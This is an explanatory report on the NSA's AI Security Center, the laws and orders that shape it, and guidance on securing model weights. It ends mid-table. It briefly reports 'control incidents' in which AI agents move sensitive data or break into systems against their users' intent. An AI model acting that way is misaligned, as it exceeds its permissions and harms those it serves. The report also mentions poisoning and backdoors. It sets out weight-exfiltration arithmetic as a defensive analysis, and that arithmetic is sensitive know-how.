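# The NSA's AI Security Center and the role of US intelligence agencies in frontier AI

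## The agencies and the terms

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer networks. In 2023 it founded an AI Security Center to help defend American artificial intelligence from foreign theft and attack. The NSA's role grew in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the agency's director responsible for deciding, after classified tests, whether an AI model has passed a certain level of hacking ability. The NSA belongs to the intelligence community, the US agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates that community, assesses foreign AI and, since October 2026, has led a federal AI task force.

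The White House understandably turned to the NSA for the tests. Judging how well a model can break into computers takes people who know how to do it, and the NSA has employed them for decades. Its elite hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, dates from the 1990s, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). But the NSA is a spy agency that does most of its work in secret and directs its spying abroad. The models to be tested come from American companies, and the likely victims of a capable hacking model include hospitals, banks and local utilities that have no dealings with spies. In August 2026 a top NSA official said the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary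 testing program. The White House finished the program's framework that month but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The NSA's two missions

The NSA has two missions. In signals intelligence, it intercepts foreign communications and other electronic signals and passes what it learns to policymakers and the military. In cybersecurity, the NSA describes its work as countering threats to national security systems, with a focus on the companies that supply the military and on the security of weapons. The agency also enables "computer network operations", a term that covers breaking into an adversary's machines. It is a combat support agency of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), so its director answers to the defense secretary. The current director, Army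 General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks.

The two missions draw on the same knowledge but can call for opposite uses of it. Someone who finds an unknown flaw in widely used software can report it so the maker fixes it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into a foreign target's computers. An AI model that is good at finding flaws raises the same choice on a larger scale. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the June order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and the NSA has a professional interest in both.

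How the NSA will organize its own AI work is unsettled. In September 2026 Rudd told staff that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates, covering China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak, who relied on unnamed sources and got no comment from the NSA, reported that the new centers should be fully working by January. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for work with industry, under which the agency's website lists the AI Security Center. About a decade ago the agency tried to merge its offensive and defensive organizations, and current and former officials still consider the attempt a failure that added to the confusion.

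The NSA director's strongest powers over other organizations' computers concern national security systems. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a one-page House Republican Policy Committee brief on the June order, summarizes the legal definition as systems that the federal government runs, or that others run on its behalf, for intelligence, cryptology tied to national security, or military command, or as an integral part of a weapon. The statute also covers systems that hold classified information, and it excludes routine business such as payroll. National Security Directive 42, issued by the president in 1990, made the NSA director the "National Manager" for these systems and set up the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that writes policy for them. The National Manager approves the systems' encryption and looks for weaknesses in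 them. A 2022 memorandum from President Biden added the power to issue binding directives to the agencies that run them.

The NSA used its National Manager authority in 2026 when it announced measures to protect national security systems against future quantum computers. The White House relied on the same authority for AI in June 2026, when it issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It told the DNI, the defense secretary and the NSA director, the last "under his National Manager authorities", to write baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies.

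A commercial data center where a company trains AI models is not ordinarily a national security system, so the National Manager cannot order the company to make even minor security changes there. The NSA can still offer advice, warnings and help.

### What the DNI controls

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to coordinate agencies that had failed to share what they knew. The DNI advises the president on intelligence, sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, and puts together their main budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) is the DNI's staff.

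Most of the agencies sit inside departments and take their day-to-day orders from the department's secretary rather than the DNI. The DNI can, for example, make Chinese AI chips a priority for the whole intelligence community, but the NSA still carries out its interceptions under its own chain of command in the Defense Department.

The two presidential documents of June 2026 show this division. In NSPM-11, the White House told the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies", from chips to governance, where they threaten American security or competitiveness. Executive Order 14409, which covers tests of American developers' models, does not mention the DNI. Jay Clayton, the DNI, still has a role in domestic AI policy because Trump chose him to lead the new task force, as Xinhua reported in *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).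 The DNI's ordinary powers over intelligence would not have given him that role.

### The civilian agencies

Like the NSA, the Commerce Department tests frontier models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates them under voluntary agreements with developers, which also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

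In November 2026, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its officials were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to the version carried by PBS News (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can issue binding directives to federal agencies but can only advise private utilities. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), CISA helps design the classified tests. It is also to make it easier for places like rural hospitals and community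 banks to get cyber defence tools, including in some cases the strongest models.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is a civilian official in the White House who coordinates cyber policy across the government. The NSA director is to consult him when deciding which models pass the threshold. He may also help run CAISI. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report by The Information that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the center. The source was an unnamed Commerce official.

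The Treasury's role in the order is less expected, because it is a civilian department that mainly handles public money and the financial system. It shares the job of building the classified tests with the Defense Department and Homeland Security. It must also form a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate their searches for software flaws, check what they find, and decide which repairs to release first.

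These bodies often advise the public together, and the NSA takes part. On October 20, 2026, the NSA's AI Security Center, CAISI, CISA and others released ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant real-world actions their users did not intend, such as moving sensitive data or breaking into a system during a test. On December 2, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement on AI and encryption.

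Readers who look up these documents will find different names. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). By October, the AI Security Center had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

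### Models, weights and distillation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A thief would want its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing the weights takes a lot of computing and money, but they can be copied like any other file. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it to drop the refusals its developer built in.

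An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Nobody needs to steal the weights, and the developer cannot recall the model if someone later finds it more dangerous than expected.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting imitation is often useful, and the developer does not need the original weights to make it. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The White House wrote in NSPM-11 that American companies need help against "malicious distillation attacks", but did not define the phrase. A company can protect its weights from theft with secure networks and careful vetting of staff, but a distiller may sign up as an ordinary paying customer, so the company has to notice something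 odd in the pattern of questions.

### Two official meanings of "frontier"

The House Republican Policy Committee explains the June order with a definition from ODNI guidance, in which a frontier model is any "general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". Performance is measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability, so anyone with internet access can make a fair guess at which models qualify. A model that led the field two years ago drops out of the category as newer ones surpass it.

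The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a threshold of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the tests behind that threshold are classified. General ability is not part of the definition. On the order's wording, a narrow model trained only to find software flaws could be covered even if it failed ODNI's definition, and a leading general model that was poor at hacking could be a frontier model for ODNI but not for the NSA. The two definitions also work differently over time. If the order's threshold stays where it is while AI improves, more and more models will pass it, including cheap ones well behind the leaders. The agencies could raise the threshold, but outsiders might not know.

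The order does not make it quite clear who sets the threshold. It tells three departments to develop the tests and set the level jointly, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with others. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads this as letting the director both write the standard and decide who meets it, with no outside check. That seems the natural reading, though the joint drafting gives the Treasury and CISA some say in the standard. NSPM-11 does not help, because it refers to "the most advanced frontier models" but does not include the term among its eleven definitions.

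### Classification

Officials classify information when its release could harm national security. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set out three levels based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Intelligence agencies often add further restrictions to protect their sources and methods. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level, which the government grants after a background investigation. The person also needs a "need to know", meaning that their government work requires that particular information. A CAISI scientist with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no automatic right to see the NSA's test results. An engineer without a clearance may not see a classified threshold, even if she built the model being tested.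 The June order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify when sharing is appropriate.

| Job | Who does it | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | NSA, CAISI | The NSA runs classified tests of hacking ability; CAISI evaluates models by agreement with developers |
| Protecting systems and models | NSA, CISA, the companies | The NSA covers national security systems and CISA civilian federal networks; companies guard their own weights, with government help if they want it |
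| Assessing foreign AI | DNI, with the intelligence agencies | The DNI sets priorities; the agencies collect and analyse |
| Advising the public | CISA, CAISI, NSA, National Cyber Director | Published guidance and joint statements, which private companies are free to ignore |

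## The AI Security Center: its founding and legal duties

General Paul Nakasone, the outgoing director of the NSA and head of Cyber Command, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, at the National Press Club in Washington. An NSA study had identified securing AI models against theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone said the study had found a "clear need" to focus on AI security, as Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*.

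The new center was to bring together the NSA's existing work on AI security, according to *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023). Nakasone placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which helps protect the defense industrial base, the companies that supply the military. He argued that the job suited the NSA because its director is the National Manager for national security systems and because the agency has long-standing ties to those suppliers. Neither reason fully applies to an AI company that trains models for the public and sells nothing to the military.

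Nakasone directed the center to use foreign intelligence to learn what adversaries were planning, help write best practices, develop ways to evaluate AI systems and judge their risks, and help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. He defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A model might learn the wrong thing if someone planted false data in its training set, or reveal the wrong thing if a user coaxed confidential records out of it. He also wanted to stop foreign actors from stealing American AI. A year later, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, similarly told a conference that the center could add value by protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people used them properly, according to the U.S. Air Force.

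### Section 6504

Congress gave the center a legal basis fifteen months after its announcement, through the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). President Biden signed the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which included that year's intelligence act, on December 23, 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")* required the NSA director to establish the center within 90 days, by March 23, 2025. The deadline made little difference because the center had already existed for well over a year.

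The more important rule limits the director's power to close the center. A director can usually abolish an office as easily as announce it, but section 6504 bars the director from closing this one until three years after enactment, on December 23, 2027. At least six months before closing it, the director must also send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the reasons and describing the center's effectiveness and the resources at stake. To close the center on the first permitted day, the director would have to report by June 23, 2027.

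That could complicate the NSA's current reorganization. Congress put the center "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center", whose future is unsettled. General Rudd could presumably have the AI Security Center's staff work closely with the new AI mission center. But if he dissolved the Collaboration Center before December 2027, he would still have to keep the AI Security Center, and he might need Congress to change the law that places it there.

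Congress called the threat "counter-artificial intelligence". This means "techniques or procedures to extract information about the behavior or characteristics" of an AI system, or to learn how to manipulate one, in order to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. The attacker wants to get at secrets, corrupt the system or stop it working. An adjacent system could be a database that the model can search.

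Purpose is essential to the definition. A foreign agent who tricks a model into leaking data in order to get that data is practicing counter-AI, but a company's own tester who uses the same trick so that colleagues can fix the leak is not. The definition fits ordinary theft less well, because a spy can copy model weights from a badly guarded server without learning anything about how the model behaves. Distillation is harder to place. A distiller extracts information about a model's behavior but may be paying for every answer, and lawyers could argue about whether that subverts the model's confidentiality.

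Under Section 6504, the center develops guidance on preventing or limiting counter-AI techniques and promotes secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and parts of the defense industrial base. The director may give it any other functions he considers appropriate. This gives him a lot of room to expand the center's work, but no new power over people outside the government.

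### The test bed Congress dropped

An earlier version of the law, the *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), proposed in June 2024 that the center also offer academic and private researchers a subsidized research test bed, a secure computing environment for experiments. Researchers could have used it to study the security of companies' proprietary models, if the companies agreed. The director could have restricted what they published only as needed to protect classified information or the companies' proprietary information. Other federal agencies could also have used the test bed, at cost.

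The proposal would also have required the center to coordinate with NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Section 6504 omits both this requirement and the test bed.

Outside researchers lost a promising way to get access to models that they otherwise study mostly on terms set by the developers. A university team could have had help with its computing costs, access to a model in a secure setting, and a presumption in favor of publishing. Some of its findings would have become public, which is less likely when the NSA does the testing itself. Section 6504 also does not require the center to work with CAISI, although both now have a role in testing frontier models.

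It's hard to know how much the test bed would have achieved. Companies could have refused to take part, and researchers would have learned very little without their models. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, since they told the director to consider contractual incentives for companies that supplied models. Congress would also have had to keep paying for the test bed. The director could still build something similar under his general power to add functions, but he does not have to.

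### Section 6601

A year later, Congress addressed theft more directly. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, gave the center the added function of developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". This includes theft by spies who break into a poorly secured server, whether or not they know anything about the model.

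The NSA director has three duties in preparing the guidance. He must identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity and on problems unique to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states. He must also identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would most help an adversary who gained access to them. These could include parts that would speed up the adversary's own AI work or let it tamper with American systems. Finally, he must identify strategies for detecting, protecting against and recovering from attacks.

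The director must then publish the guidance, but the law lets him share it at classified or unclassified levels with the agencies, researchers and companies he considers appropriate. A classified document sent to a few cleared companies would arguably satisfy the law. Congress set no deadline and let the director decide whether to update the guidance, even though the technology changes quickly.

The director "may collaborate, on a voluntary basis" with other agencies, research groups and companies on the safety and security of AI models, and may provide computing resources for this work. This restores a little of the dropped test bed. The director could lend a university computing time, for example, but researchers are not guaranteed access to proprietary models or freedom to publish.

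Congress can bind companies to security rules through contracts, as in section 1513 of the same defense act. That section requires the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it adopts, and those standards will become requirements in the relevant contracts (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Section 6601 does not tie the center's guidance to contracts, so developers do not have to follow it.

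### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Presidents have also given the center tasks. In October 2024, two months before section 6504 became law, President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also known as NSM-25. He told the NSA, acting through the center, to develop within 120 days the ability to run rapid, classified tests of whether AI models could help with offensive cyber operations. The deadline fell on February 21, 2025, a month after he left office. He also made NIST's AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers on voluntary testing, so the civilian institute would deal with the companies while the NSA supplied classified expertise on hacking.

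President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5, 2026, when he issued NSPM-11. Testing remained part of the NSA's work, but now under Executive Order 14409, which he had signed three days earlier. The center kept its duties under sections 6504 and 6601, which only Congress can remove.

NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI into use across the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House built it on four "pillars": adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source products, assuring that systems are reliable and controllable, and holding commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. To meet these aims, the rest of the memorandum orders new policies, better access to models and computing, and recruitment and training. Most of the orders have deadlines of 90 or 120 days, which fell on September 3 and October 3, 2026.

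| Due in 2026 | Task | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| September 3 | Issue a policy on AI use in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| September 3 | Plan for secure computing centers and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget director, in coordination with the NSA director and others |
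| October 3 | Speed up buying of advanced models from several vendors | Defense secretary, DNI and heads of agencies with intelligence units |
| October 3 | Form partnerships with willing AI companies | Defense and energy secretaries, DNI, and the NSA director through the AI Security Center |
| October 3 | Write a joint AI security strategy with baseline practices | DNI, defense secretary and NSA director |
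| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI systems | Defense secretary through the NSA director, and the DNI |

The memorandum names the AI Security Center only once, in connection with the partnerships with companies. The NSA director may well assign the center some of his other tasks, but the published text does not require him to. A classified annex, also due by September 3, may contain further orders.

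All of these deadlines have passed, but the lack of a public document would not prove that an agency missed its deadline. Four senior officials review the joint security strategy before publication, and the test methods are to be published only "where appropriate". The partnerships could exist without any announcement.

Outsiders disagree about the memorandum's significance. The Small Wars Journal described the center as "now formally positioned as the center of enterprise AI defense", which seems too strong for an office with one named task. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, was more worried about the government's own use of AI. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

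### The fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would bring back the test bed. The center would again offer subsidized access to academic and private researchers, with the same limits on restricting publication. The bill expressly includes testing models before their release. It would also require the director to share guidance based on that testing, which companies could choose to use to fix weaknesses or make their models harder for foreign governments to misuse. The bill does not restore the duty to coordinate with NIST.

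The drafters seem to have reused the 2024 text without checking it against later events. They refer to computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. They also insert the test bed as the third item in the center's list of functions, apparently without noticing that section 6601 had already added a third item, so the list would have two items numbered four. These mistakes are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had yet worked out how the test bed would operate in 2026.

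Section 701 would give the center 180 days to start a three-year pilot program for sharing intelligence with AI companies about foreign attempts to exploit their systems, including sabotage, break-ins and efforts to copy a model's abilities without permission. The center would have to find ways to remove sources and methods or lower the classification so that companies could use the warnings. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity. Information they gave the government in return would be exempt from release under public records laws.

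The program would be open only to developers and operators that already serve an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. A company without such work would not qualify, even though foreign thieves might be just as interested in its model weights. The director could not choose participants in a way that gave one company a commercial advantage over another, or exclude a company for its political views.

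Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill from the committee on May 20, 2026, and it was placed on the Senate calendar, so the full Senate can debate it. It adds nothing to the center's duties unless Congress enacts it. The previous two intelligence acts each became law as part of an annual defense bill. Some sections of this bill may not survive, given the test bed's fate in 2024.

### The new name, and what is public

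Trump's order of September 29, 2026 changed the center's name but not its legal duties. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress.

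The NSA adopted the new name fairly quickly. On October 1, the menu on an NSA web page about its plans for quantum-resistant encryption still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. By October 20, the NSA (2026) was using "Super Intelligence Security Center" in a press release. Other agencies have been slower. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some still said "AI" in early December. Section 6504 still uses the old name.

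The center's mission also appears unchanged. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still defines the center's work as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", a phrase Nakasone used in 2023. The page also claims "decades-long SI expertise", which is odd if "super intelligence" is taken literally.

The same page lists no leader, staff numbers or budget. Nakasone did not say in 2023 who would run the center or how large it might become. In September 2026, Matishak, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had chosen a head for its new AI mission center. It is unclear whether that person will also oversee the AI Security Center. Nakasone, now retired, thinks the wider overhaul is "probably needed" but warned that it depends on good execution and on a workforce facing more retirements (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul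 is ‘probably needed’*).

The center's budget is secret. In the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), Congress put the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule that goes to the president and the two appropriations committees. The president may make the schedule public only in narrow circumstances. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the center has the money or people to do what Congress has asked of it.

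### Power over private developers

The center cannot order a private AI developer to do anything. Under section 6504 it develops guidance and promotes good practice, and under section 6601 its work with companies is voluntary. In NSPM-11, the White House asked for partnerships with "willing" companies. The proposal for an intelligence-sharing program would also ban using the program to set standards or requirements for AI development.

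The NSA director gained authority over the government's own systems in June 2026. On June 12, Trump signed another memorandum that strengthened the director's role as National Manager and set new baseline security requirements for national security systems, according to MeriTalk. The memorandum would affect a developer only if the developer ran such a system for the government or supplied a model for one.

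The government has more leverage over companies that want its business. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The defense secretary, the DNI and other agency heads must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. These powers belong to the officials who control the contracts, but a company that relies on defense work might hesitate to refuse an NSA request.

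The center can probably persuade companies best by sharing what it knows. A company that learns from the NSA that a foreign intelligence service is targeting its engineers has good reason to listen to the agency's advice. But a company with no government contracts could refuse every request from the center without breaking any of these laws.

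## Guidance on protecting model weights

The AI Security Center cannot order a company to guard its models, so its public work is mostly advice. The advice matters a great deal for model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the product of the data, computing and research that went into training for almost none of the cost.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

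A model's architecture is hard to keep secret because many engineers need to know it, and one of them could leave with it memorized. The weights fill an enormous file, and very few people need to read all of it. RAND therefore considered the weights both the most valuable thing to steal and one of the easier things to protect.

A company can't do anything about a stolen copy of its weights on someone else's computers, whereas it can change a stolen password. By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked irreversibly, and RAND thought there were arguably two. Its examples were Meta's language model, which spread online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral. A stolen model that can find flaws in hospital software will still be able to do so a year later, even if newer models have overtaken it commercially.

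### Deploying AI Systems Securely

The center published its main advice on weights, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024, about half a year after Nakasone announced the center. CISA, the FBI and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed the guidance.

The agencies wrote the guidance for organizations that run AI systems built by others, such as a military supplier that installs a commercial model on its own servers. They referred people who design and develop AI to separate guidelines, but much of the advice on weights would still suit a frontier developer.

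The agencies recommended that only privileged users have access to the weights, under two-person control so that nobody can access them alone. They also recommended that administrators log in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key, and work from specially secured computers.

The agencies were unusually forceful about isolation, telling organizations to "aggressively isolate weight storage". They suggested a protected vault in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They also advised organizations to disable hardware connections they don't need and to guard against emanations, faint signals that a nearby spy can sometimes use to reconstruct what a computer is doing. The interface for querying the model should return only the data a task requires, since an attacker can use extra detail to work out what the model contains.

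The agencies also recommended encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them on request. A thief who took only the encrypted file could not use it. For archived models, the agencies warned against storing the keys with the encrypted files.

The agencies advised organizations to log the model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to set up automatic alerts. Long runs of repetitive queries, for example, can indicate an automated attack. The agencies also wanted the logs kept on storage that nobody can alter, so that an intruder couldn't erase the evidence.

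*Deploying AI Systems Securely* gives less advice on insiders. Two-person control helps, and the paper's closing summary adds behavior analytics, which is software that learns how each user normally works and flags unusual activity. But the paper does not recommend background checks or explain how to deal with an employee whom a foreign service has bribed or threatened.

All of this is sensible, but an organization that follows it cannot tell when it has done enough. For example, the agencies asked for hardware protections "as feasible" but did not say which attackers those protections should keep out.

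### Data security and supply chains

The center's next major document, *AI Data Security* (May 2025), was about training data. It had the same co-signers as the earlier document except Canada. NSA recommended it especially to the Defense Department, its suppliers and the people who run national security systems.

The agencies were mainly worried about sabotage. Someone who slips false records into a training set can change how the model behaves without touching the weights directly. The ten recommended practices include checking where data came from, requiring digital signatures on changes, and properly erasing old drives.

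None of the ten practices deals specifically with weights, but several resemble the earlier advice on protecting them. The agencies advised organizations to sort data by sensitivity and restrict access accordingly, process it in secure enclaves, and encrypt it with AES-256, which the agencies expect to withstand quantum computers. They also advised keeping a signed, append-only record of changes to the data, and warned organizations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

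A later joint information sheet covers the AI supply chain, which includes models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The sheet warns of models with hidden backdoors or malware, which is more useful to a buyer deciding whether a model is safe to install than to a developer worried about theft. NIST has also asked for public comments on a draft analysis of AI data center security, which is more relevant to preventing theft.

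### The guidance Congress ordered

In December 2025, Congress directed the center to write guidance on preventing theft by foreign states. It is unclear whether the NSA has issued it. The documents from 2024 and May 2025 predate the law, and the agencies' October 2026 guidance mainly concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions.

The NSA may have shared a classified version with a few companies, as the law allows, or it may not have finished one. Even companies that received a classified version would have trouble using it, because the engineers who set up storage and logins often lack the clearance to read it.

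In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which would require the center to write an "AI Security Playbook". Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young sponsored a Senate version, according to SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook*. Congress had not passed the bill by January 2026. Section 6601 looks like a shorter version of the same idea.

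The playbook would cover any advanced AI whose theft the NSA director judged to be a grave threat to national security. Examples include models that match human experts at hacking, chemical or biological weapons work, or AI self-improvement. Under the bill, theft includes spying by insiders and misuse of public interfaces, and the possible thieves include wealthy private groups as well as states.

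The bill differs from section 6601 mainly in what it would make public. The director would have to include an unclassified portion with general guidelines, and send Congress a final report within 270 days, with a version for the public. Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex. Developers without clearances would at least get the basic advice, and Congress would know if the NSA missed the deadline.

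The director would also have to say which levels of security, if any, would need "substantial involvement" by the government in building or overseeing AI. This would include describing a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility, with staff vetting, security clearances and measures against spies. By its terms, the request for those levels does not authorize regulation. But the NSA would have to say at what point a private company can no longer protect its models alone, an awkward question it has avoided in its published advice.

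To write the playbook, NSA staff would interview experts, visit AI companies' development sites, and work with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect models from nation-states. RAND, which runs several federally funded centers, would be an obvious candidate.

### RAND's five security levels

Unlike the NSA's advice, RAND's report includes a scale that ties security measures to the attackers they are meant to stop. The scale has five levels, and each includes the protections of the levels below it.

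| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the largest such operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
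| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribery, extortion and an armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as using a USB cable that cost $180 and could give an attacker full remote control of a device.

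The experts then helped estimate how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. If a method scored above 1 for some kind of attacker, RAND put the defense against that method in the level meant to stop that attacker. Eight of the 38 methods appeared feasible only for the state operations that levels 4 and 5 address, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

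The lower levels are better supported than the upper ones, because the experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers but disagreed much more about states and spying methods such as wiretaps. RAND suspected that its scores understated the danger, partly because many of the national security experts said that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

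RAND was pessimistic about the top of the scale. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND doubted current methods could secure future models that need to interact with the internet. This is a problem for companies whose business depends on models answering questions online.

### Where developers stand

The public evidence on where companies fall on this scale is poor. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that nobody states this publicly. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies would probably confine them to data centers over time. Guarding the main copy of the weights does little good if a second copy is on a laptop, and RAND lists less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft.

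In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which suggests something like RAND's level 3. This is the company's own account, which can't show how well the controls work.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an attempt to define what level 5 would require, building on NIST's standard catalog of security controls. Security experts, frontier AI companies and government partners worked on it together, and in May 2026 they acknowledged that some of the requirements were "significant departures" from current practice. Leading developers had therefore probably not reached level 5, but this doesn't show how far short they were.

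### How a theft might work

RAND observed that the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, makes theft easier to notice or prevent. A one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) would take about 2.2 hours to copy out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief could shorten those three months. If the developer stores each weight with 16 bits, rounding the weights to 4 bits would cut the transfer to about 23 days, with some loss of quality. The thief could also split the original file among 100 machines. If each machine had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, the transfer would take only about 22 hours, so the developer should cap the combined flow out of the secure area.

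The cap is harder to apply to a model that serves customers. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words each second, enough to answer several hundred people at once but not millions. A company could send answers through a gateway that allows only short pieces of text and block nearly everything else. In 2024 the NSA recommended firewalls that permit only approved connections, but its advice on protecting weights did not include a speed limit.

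A foreign intelligence service would have to get through several other controls before the transfer began. Many of those controls are much less effective against an insider.

| Step | Controls that can stop or reveal it | How an insider gets past them |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the network | Phishing-resistant logins, prompt software updates | Already has an account |
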